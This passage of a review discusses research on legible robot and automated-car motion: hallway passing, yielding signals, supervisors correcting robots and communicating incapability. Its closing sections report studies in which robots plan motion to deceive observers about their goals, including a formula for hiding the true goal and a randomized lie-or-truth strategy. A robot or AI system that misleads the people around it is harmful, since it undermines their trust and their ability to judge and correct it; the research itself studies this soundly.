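A planner could make up for this by exaggerating more, but a hallway leaves little room to do so. Suppose the imaginary goals are 5 meters ahead, 0.6 meters to the left and right of the midline, and C is path length. After moving 1 meter forward, the robot is 0.4 meters to the right of the midline. With a β of 20 per meter, the person is 91 percent sure that it will keep to that side. If distraction halves β, they are only 77 percent sure, and the robot would have to be 0.8 meters to the right to make them 91 percent sure again. In a hallway 2 meters wide, its center would then be 20 centimeters from the wall.

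The controllers in the experiments did not adjust β to the person, but Goyal and colleagues expected legible motion to help distracted people more than attentive ones. They reasoned that an attentive person can help avoid a collision, while a distracted person needs a clearer signal.

In the second study, another 45 people did the sticker task while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. The study tested three of the controllers. The listening task took some attention, since these participants rated their mental effort at 8.6 out of 21, compared with 4.1 in the first study, and walked about 14 percent more slowly.

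The coordination gains persisted when people were distracted. Conflict-resolution time was 2.35 seconds with Social Momentum, 1.78 with the adaptive side and 0.81 with no legibility, and all the differences were significant. The robot also did more of the avoiding with either legible method than with no legibility. People changed speed significantly more gently with Social Momentum than with no legibility, but not with the adaptive side.

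Attentive participants rated both adaptive methods more competent than the robot with no legibility, but distracted participants rated all three about the same. Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted people may respond to movement at the edge of their attention without forming much of an impression of it. If so, a questionnaire is a poor way to measure whether legible motion helps someone who is on the phone.

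The researchers did not find the larger benefit they had predicted under distraction. Social Momentum's advantage over no legibility was 1.54 seconds with distraction and 1.35 seconds without, and there was no statistical evidence that distraction changed the effect of any controller on any measure. In a further analysis, Social Momentum's advantage in gentler walking seemed to grow among faster walkers, especially distracted ones. But the overall test for such a pattern was not significant, so it would need to be tested in a later study.

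The distraction was also mild compared with a busy station. Participants set off at the sound of a gong and knew that a robot would come toward them every time, and 91 percent of them answered all the questions correctly. The robot was slow enough that they may not have worried about a collision. Someone who doesn't know a robot is in the hallway could miss its swing.

### A signal, or just more room?

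People may settle on a side early because the robot has shown which side it will take, because it has followed a custom they share, or because it has moved out of their way. The fixed-side robot helps to rule out custom as the explanation. In 69 percent of encounters across the first study, the person and the robot passed on the same customary side. When the robot gave no signal of its side, people mostly chose this side themselves, in 76 percent of encounters with no legibility and 81 percent with destination legibility. The fixed-side robot chose its side at random and so broke the custom about half the time, but people still settled on a side almost a second earlier with it than with either of those two robots.

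It is harder to separate signaling from giving way, because a robot that shows a side by moving toward it also leaves more space on the other. People also settle early on a side when they walk past a cart parked against a wall, without having to infer what it intends. Even with Social Momentum, people did about three quarters of the avoidance, which suggests that the robot didn't solve the problem alone. But they could have been heading for the larger gap. An experiment could test this by having the robot indicate its side with a light while it stayed in the middle of the hallway for longer.

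The two adaptive methods are designed to both signal and give way. If the adaptive robot correctly predicts that you will keep to the right-hand wall, it takes the other side, and you can keep walking without inferring anything. In Keenan and Dessing's virtual handovers, people likewise did well when the robot followed their hand to wherever they reached.

Adapting to people improved their opinion of the robot more clearly than it improved coordination. People rated the robot as more competent and less discomforting when it adapted its passing side than when the side was fixed, but there was no significant difference in how long conflicts took to resolve or how abruptly people changed speed. One participant said that the fixed-side robot "didn't adapt to my walking style". Social Momentum settled conflicts earlier than the other two passing-side methods. But it also made the widest and earliest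 swings, and the researchers had tuned each controller separately, so adaptation may not be why it settled conflicts earlier.

An adaptive robot must do even more of the modeling. At the counter, the planner only had to predict what the person would conclude from a movement. In the hallway, it must also predict what the person is about to do, while the person is responding to the robot. The planners in this study made this second prediction crudely, by assuming that the person would keep walking straight, and corrected their mistakes by replanning a twentieth of a second later.

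More cautious predictions can stop a robot from moving at all. If it allows for everything that each person in a crowd might do, it may find no safe path. Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe this "freezing robot problem" and a practical remedy, which is for the robot to expect people to cooperate by making room. People then don't have to work out the robot's plan, but they still have to move aside for it.

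### Reading a car from its speed

A pedestrian waiting to cross a road also has to work out who goes first. An automated car can hardly swing to one side to show its intention, so people have to judge it by the car's speed and where it slows down. According to *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), pedestrians often take a low approach speed as a sign that the car is yielding, especially if it stops farther from the crosswalk. They also become more willing to accept a short gap the longer they wait, so the same movement can lead to different decisions depending on when it occurs during the wait.

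The most comfortable way for a car to stop is hard to read. The time gap is the car's distance from the crossing divided by its speed, and while the car brakes it changes every second by

braking × distance / speed² − 1

Suppose a car is 40 meters from a crossing and moving at 10 meters per second, a gap of 4 seconds. If it keeps its speed, the gap shrinks by one second every second. If it brakes just hard enough to stop at the crossing, at 1.25 meters per second squared, the gap still shrinks by half a second every second. To make the gap grow, the car must brake more than twice as hard as it needs to. The smooth stop is predictable but not very legible, like the direct reach for a cup.

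Amann, Probst and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model*, built a planner that takes this into account. It assumes that a pedestrian looks at the car once a second and each time decides to cross with the probability

0.63 / (1 + exp(−1.2 × (gap − 5))) + 0.37 / (1 + exp(−1.7 × (change in gap − 0.5)))

The first part increases with the size of the gap, and the second with how fast the gap is growing. The formula gives these results after three looks for the car 40 meters away, if braking begins at once.

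| What the car does | Gap after 2 seconds | Chance that the pedestrian has decided to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 2 s | 27% |
| Brakes just enough to stop at the crossing | 3 s | 39% |
| Brakes twice as hard | 5 s | 82% |

The planner tries many speed profiles, predicts the pedestrian's response to each, and weighs ride comfort and the car's travel time against the pedestrian's wait. At 10 meters per second and 30 meters from the pedestrian, the car keeps going, because the planner predicts that people will take the steady speed to mean that the car won't yield. At 40 meters, the car yields and brakes early enough for the gap to grow. At 90 meters, the gap is so long that people need no signal. Amann and colleagues took the numbers in their formula from earlier experiments and tested the planner only in simulation.

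Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023), in *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians’ crossing decisions*, tested how pedestrians respond to early and late braking. Thirty participants stood in a room-sized simulator as a driverless car approached at 25, 40 or 55 kilometers per hour. The car braked at once, braked late or didn't brake. In one task, participants crossed if they wished, and in another, they saw only part of the approach and judged whether the car was stopping for them. When the car braked early, they crossed earlier and were more accurate in judging that it was yielding.

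They also tended to think that a slow car was yielding even when it wasn't. People make this kind of mistake when they assume efficient behavior without knowing all the reasons for it, and so conclude that a car that could go faster must be slowing for someone. When the gap was long, though, people were less likely to cross in front of a slower car, even though they were more likely to think it was yielding. With the same 6-second gap, a car at 55 kilometers per hour is more than twice as far away as one at 25. People may therefore have decided from the gap alone, without first working out whether the car was yielding.

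### Slowing down for some other reason

A car's braking is ambiguous to a pedestrian when the car might be braking for something else. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?*, used virtual reality to put pedestrians between an approaching automated car and a queue at a red light. The car either braked to let the pedestrian cross or braked more gently to join the queue. The researchers analyzed 2,610 trials from 29 people.

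In more than 40 percent of trials, people crossed as soon as the previous car had passed, while the next one was still at least 39 meters away. The other trials showed whether people could read the next car's braking. When that car had no special lights, they crossed while it was between 39 and 6 meters away in 21 percent of the trials in which it was yielding, and in 11 percent of those in which it was slowing for the queue. They could evidently tell the two apart to some extent. But in another 35 percent of the yielding trials, they waited until the car had almost stopped, when reading its movement could no longer save them much time.

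An explicit signal made people bolder whether or not the car was yielding. Flashing headlights, which British drivers often use to mean "go ahead", preceded 11 of the 14 virtual collisions, all of them with cars that were slowing for the queue. Over repeated trials, participants became more cautious about the flashes and went back to relying on the car's movement.

Cars turning at an intersection pose the same problem, since they have to slow down whether or not they are going to yield. Harkin studied them in *Interaction at Intersections*, using two laboratory experiments with videos and a field study in which pedestrians and cyclists in real traffic met a car that only seemed to be driving itself. People crossed more confidently and felt safer when a car braked early and continuously, while abrupt movements made them more careful. In the field study, people paid more attention to the seemingly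 automated car. People may therefore watch an unfamiliar-looking vehicle more closely than an ordinary one, at least until they are used to it.

### Robots and cars in ordinary use

In experiments, the robot's movement usually has a purpose that participants can discover, but robots in everyday use also stop for reasons that nobody around them can see. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two kinds of cleaning robots among passengers at a large European airport. In one scene, a robot stopped in the path of a couple and a mother with a child. All four people stopped too, and after a few seconds they started to walk around it. The robot then moved into the path that the mother and child had just chosen, and the mother had to pull the child along to get past.

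When the robot stopped, it looked to people as if it was offering to let them go first. Stopping is a safe way to avoid a collision, but here it sent the wrong signal. People can't tell whether a stopped robot is yielding or stuck, which Brown and colleagues call the "halting problem".

In another scene, people in a café queue did understand where the robot was going. It was heading for the space between the first and second person, so they stepped apart to let it through. The robot failed to recognize that they were making room. It stopped, turned its wheel one way and then the other, and went around the queue. Making its goal clearer would not have helped, because the people already understood it.

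Self-driving cars cause similar confusion at junctions where drivers have to take turns. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) describes cars that researchers filmed at four-way stops in the United States. The cars stopped, took a long time to decide, and sometimes started at the same moment as another car, which made them stop again. Human drivers couldn't tell whether the self-driving cars were going. The University of Copenhagen (2023) describes an earlier study in which members of the same group analyzed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos.

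These researchers looked for moments when something went wrong, so their recordings show how misunderstandings develop but not how often they occur. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarizes the experience of a journalist in San Francisco who stepped out at a marked crosswalk and waited to see whether driverless Waymo taxis would stop. In a week, he recorded more than a dozen that drove on as he tried to cross. His experience has the same limitation as the researchers' recordings.

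A car that is hard to read can still be safer than a human driver. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in four US cities, in which Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. Crash rates don't include the time people spend at the curb or at a four-way stop trying to work out what the car will do.

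## Does a readable robot help people judge and correct it?

Legible motion shows only the robot's goal. When the arm at the tea counter swings toward the green cup, a person can tell where the hand is going, but not whether the robot can lift the cup without spilling it, why it chose that cup, or whether anyone ordered green. A supervisor needs to know these things to decide when to step in.

### What a clear goal leaves out

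*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) distinguishes several ways a robot can fail to put a water bottle in the trash. In a slip, it attempts the right task but pushes the bottle instead of gripping it. In a lapse, it reaches toward the bottle, freezes, and returns to its resting position. In a mistake, it does a different task, such as throwing away a stapler. Legible motion can expose a mistake early, because people can see the hand heading for the stapler. Before a slip or a lapse, the hand is heading for the right object, so legible motion can reassure people even though the robot is about to fail.

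People can spot a robot's mistake only if they already know the right goal. Suppose the order calls for the green cup, but the robot's camera mistakes the blue cup for it. A supervisor who has the order will notice as soon as the arm moves toward the blue cup. But participants in the tea-order experiment learned the color from the robot's movement, so someone in their position would quickly and confidently fetch the ingredients for the wrong tea.

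Pagliarani and colleagues treat reading a robot's goals and movements separately from judging its abilities and limits. Ideally, people would trust a robot that grasps objects successfully 90 percent of the time more than one that succeeds 60 percent of the time, and they wouldn't assume that a robot that grasps well will hand things over safely. A legible reach doesn't help with either judgment, since both robots could reach for an object in the same way.

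Readability may lead people to overestimate a robot. In the 2018 pouring study by Chang and colleagues, students rated the robot as more capable when its motion was legible, although it did the same job. In Dragan's summary of the collaboration results, people trust a legible robot more and think it is more capable, but the tea makers' ratings of the legible and predictable robots mostly did not differ significantly.

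### Correcting a robot while it works

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* describes a direct test of whether legible motion helps supervisors. Sixty people each watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to put a colored shape into the hole of the same color. They could push the arm toward the right hole whenever they chose. The researchers told them the robot was learning from their corrections and that successful placements would earn them more money. In fact, the robot followed fixed plans and everyone received the maximum payment.

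Without corrections, the more competent robot would have succeeded in 75 percent of its placements and the less competent one in 25 percent. In half of the planned failures, the robot was heading for a hole of the wrong color, and in the rest it was going to miss the holes altogether. Each participant saw legible motion, predictable motion, or "illegible" motion that first headed for holes the robot did not plan to use. Each of the six combinations of competence and motion had ten participants.

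The researchers expected legible motion to help people correct the robot earlier and judge more accurately which placements would fail. They found no significant evidence of either. People stepped in late whether the motion was legible or predictable. On average, the less competent robot had only 4 or 5 percent of its path left when people stepped in. The more competent robot had 16 percent left when its motion was legible and 14 percent when it was predictable. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a less competent one the benefit of the doubt.

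The robot's competence did significantly affect people's errors, but the published error rates are hard to reconcile. The paper reports that people missed 11 percent of the less competent robot's failures and 3 percent of the more competent robot's. It also reports that failures made up 4 and 7 percent, respectively, of the placements people left uncorrected. But the less competent robot had 1,440 planned failures, and people left only 509 of its placements uncorrected. If they had missed 11 percent of the failures, about 160 of those 509 placements would have been failures, which is over 30 percent rather than 4.

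The numbers fit if the paper swapped the two labels. Four percent of 1,440 failures is about 59 missed failures, which is 12 percent of 509. On this reading, people missed 4 percent of the less competent robot's failures and 7 percent of the more competent one's. The researchers had predicted this because they expected people to trust a competent robot too much. The difference was no longer significant when they left out the first few placements, so people may have adjusted after seeing how often the robot failed.

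The kind of motion had no significant effect on either error rate, whichever way the labels are assigned. There could still be a modest benefit, because judging by the reported spread, the study could reliably detect only an effect on missed failures nearly as large as the average error rate.

Legible motion could also have done little to reveal the misses. Suppose the two goals in the earlier example, with β = 5, are holes at (1, 4) and (−1, 4), and the robot is going to put the shape down at (1.2, 4), just beside the right-hand hole. When the hand swings out to (1, 1), a person who considers only the two holes is 95 percent sure that the shape will go into the right-hand one. If they also consider the spot beside it, they give the spot a 55 percent chance and the hole 43 percent, which is little better than a guess.

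### Showing users what the robot thinks they want

In Liu and colleagues' joystick study, the robot's movement shows which object it has inferred the user wants. Users know which object they want, so they only need to recognize the robot's goal to tell whether it has inferred the wrong one.

The planner's score compares an action's probability for the inferred object with its probability for the most confusable alternative. These probabilities rise exponentially with

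R(action, goal) = distance to goal before − distance to goal after − λ_e × size of action

where λ_e is the weight on effort. A given action takes the same effort whichever object the user wants, so effort cancels in the comparison. The score therefore depends mainly on how much more progress the action makes toward one object than toward the other.

Suppose two distant objects lie 4 degrees apart as seen from the robot's hand. A small step straight toward the inferred object makes nearly as much progress toward the other. The difference is only 0.2 percent of the step's length, so the step reveals almost nothing about which object was inferred. A step aimed 30 degrees to the side of the inferred object, away from the other, still makes 87 percent as much progress toward the inferred object, but the difference grows to 3.7 percent of the step's length, about 15 times as much.

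In the simulation, correct identification of the robot's inference rose from 54 percent without legible motion to 96 percent at the medium setting and 99 percent at the highest. The share of participants who said the robot had understood what they wanted rose from 38 percent to 96 and 99 percent.

Participants rated the highest setting the most intuitive on average, at 8.35 out of 10 compared with 6.70 for the medium setting. But their average ratings for collaboration were almost the same, at 6.95 for the highest setting and 7.00 for the medium, because participants who found the highest setting too assertive rated it lower.

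With the real arm, legible assistance saved effort but took longer. The 15 participants rated collaboration at 8.2 with the assistance and 5.3 without it. Ratings of collaboration and intuitiveness correlated at 0.93, so participants may have been reporting the same overall impression in both.

The robot also takes more control as it becomes more confident. The user's input makes up 60 percent of the combined movement at first, but can fall to 20 percent when the robot is certain and close to the object. If the robot is 90 percent confident and its distance from the object is 30 percent of the size of the workspace, the user's share is 39 percent. When the robot is confident but wrong, the user can see the mistake sooner but has less control to correct it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this case.

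### Why the two studies can both be right

Liu and colleagues asked people which object the robot had inferred, which is what legible motion is meant to show. In the correction experiment, people judged whether a placement would succeed, and half of the failures did not involve a wrong hole.

The two studies also differed in when people needed the information. Liu and colleagues paused the simulation halfway, while the direct path was still ambiguous. The supervisors in the correction experiment had nothing else to do and could wait, without penalty, until the shape was almost in place and even an illegible path had become clear. Someone with a joystick has to decide at every moment how hard to steer, so they can use an early clue immediately.

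A correction experiment could test this explanation by counting wrong holes and misses separately and penalizing late corrections. If the explanation is right, legible motion should help people catch wrong holes but not misses.

### Showing what a robot can and cannot do

A robot can use its movement to show that it is unable to do something, but this takes a different formula. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, considered a robot that grips a cup too heavy for it to lift. The hand can't rise, so the planner makes other parts of the robot move as the hand would have moved. It minimizes

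Σ d(movement of body part, movement the hand should have made) + penalty for jerky motion

while keeping the hand where it got stuck. The sum covers the elbow, shoulder and base, and d measures how different two movements are. In the cup example, the robot lifts its elbow, lowers it and tries again.

The researchers showed 120 people videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks. When the robot moved in this way, 95 percent identified the correct goal, compared with 60 percent when it just repeated the movement that had failed. People also ranked the correct cause of the failure second on average among five possible causes, instead of third. But the method works only if the robot has already detected that it is stuck, and it doesn't cover failures of grasping or perception. It explains failures after they happen, so it can't warn people that a robot drops, for example, one cup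 in ten.

To predict whether a robot will succeed at a task, people need information about its record or its own estimate of its chances. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, gave people such information before showing them videos of robots doing household tasks, and analyzed answers from 101 people. Of four kinds of information, only the robot's estimated success rate for the task significantly improved predictions of success or failure. Descriptions of likely failures and success rates on similar tasks did not.

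Even with the estimate, people correctly predicted whether the robot would succeed only 61.9 percent of the time. Always predicting success would have been right about 66 percent of the time, because that was the robots' average success rate. The researchers derived the predictions from confidence ratings and counted neutral answers as predictions of failure, so people might have done better if asked directly for a prediction. Most participants still found the failure descriptions useful. For example, if a robot warns that it might drop a vase, a person can stand ready to catch it.

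### Using the same formula to mislead

A planner that can calculate which movement makes its goal clear can also calculate which one hides it. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014), in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, first showed this, and *Deceptive robot motion* (2015) extends the work to seven studies. The observer model stays the same, but the planner now minimizes

∫ P(true goal | path up to t) dt

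The robot can also maximize the probability of a decoy goal, which is the same as minimizing the probability of its real goal when there are only two goals. To stay ambiguous, it keeps the probabilities of the two goals as close together as it can.

In the example with two cups, the true goal is at (1, 4), the other cup is at (−1, 4), and β is 5.

| Path goes straight to | Probability of the true goal there | Extra length of the whole path |
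|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), legible | 95% | 7% |
| (0, 3), ambiguous | 50% | 7% |
| (−1, 1), misleading | 5% | 22% |

The robot can hide its goal for three quarters of the way without traveling farther than it does on the legible path. It has to take a longer detour to suggest the wrong cup.

Dragan and colleagues tested these strategies online with 313 people, who each watched a video of part of one movement by a dot and guessed its goal. Exaggerating toward the decoy misled them most. Many people were confident about where the ambiguous dot was going, although it was moving straight up the middle.

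The formula also worked for a real robot arm reaching for one of two bottles. In a study with 120 people, those who were wrong about the arm's goal had relied on the principle of rational action. They chose the wrong bottle because they thought the arm's first movement would be an inefficient way to reach the other one. When the arm turned toward its true target, some took the turn for an adjustment of the hand. Assuming that a robot moves efficiently helps newcomers infer its goal when its movements aren't deceptive, but it also makes them easy to mislead.

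### What happens to trust afterwards

Dragan and colleagues tested how people react to a robot that moves deceptively. Twelve people played a game in which they had to guess which of two bottles the robot would grab and take that bottle first. The robot moved predictably in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Afterwards, people rated it as a better adversary but trusted it significantly less. Some said that it had played by the rules but that they now knew it could trick them.

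Only seven of the 12 participants thought the robot had misled them on purpose. Two others thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand, and three thought the arm had to move that way, for example to stretch out. People who excuse a misleading movement in these ways may not become more careful the next time. Trust seemed to fall further among those who saw the deception as intentional, but the groups were too small to be sure.

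The tea makers had made the opposite error when they suspected that a randomly planned movement was a trick. People evidently can't reliably tell from a movement whether someone meant it to mislead them.

A robot that misleads people can also seem more competent. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) built a robot that teased people by pulling a toy ice cream cone away several times before handing it over. Ninety people experienced both the teasing and a direct handover. They enjoyed the teasing more and rated the robot slightly more competent when it teased them, but also less reliable, transparent, ethical and safe. A study that measured only perceived competence would have missed the loss of trust.

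### When a clear signal is worth believing

People learn to discount a robot that always deceives them. In the last study by Dragan and colleagues, 51 people guessed a dot's goal in six rounds and saw the true goal after each one. Exaggerating toward the decoy fooled everyone in the first round, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40 percent. By the sixth round, the ambiguous path was significantly more effective. With only two goals, people who notice that a robot always points to the wrong one can choose the other.

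The most effective strategy overall was to deceive in the first round and then choose at random between deceptive and legible motion. Dragan and colleagues derived it from a game in which the robot lies or tells the truth, and the person trusts or distrusts it. The person wins a point for a correct guess and loses one for a wrong one. If the robot lies with probability p, a person who trusts it wins 1 − 2p points on average, and one who distrusts it wins 2p − 1. When p is one half, both averages are zero, so the person can't gain by trusting or distrusting the robot.

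The same reasoning shows how much honesty matters at the tea counter. Suppose the hand swings out to (1, 1), which makes a person who takes movement at face value 95 percent sure of the right-hand cup. A deceptive robot reaching for the left-hand cup could make exactly the same swing. If the person knows that the robot is truthful with probability h, their confidence in the right-hand cup should be

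0.95 × h + 0.05 × (1 − h)

The chance that the swing indicates the robot's true goal is 86 percent if the robot is truthful nine times out of ten, and 50 percent if it is truthful half the time. A wider swing can't raise the chance above 90 percent in the first case and doesn't help in the second. Legible motion therefore informs people only if the robot is signaling its true goal. They have to learn whether it is from earlier reaches or from someone who knows how the robot works, because they can't tell from the swing.

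A robot can also mislead people by accident. Dragan and colleagues point out that a planner can detect and avoid this by using the formula to check whether a path would make the wrong goal seem likely. But the check relies on the observer model, so it would miss a goal that the person has in mind and the model leaves out, such as the sugar bowl.
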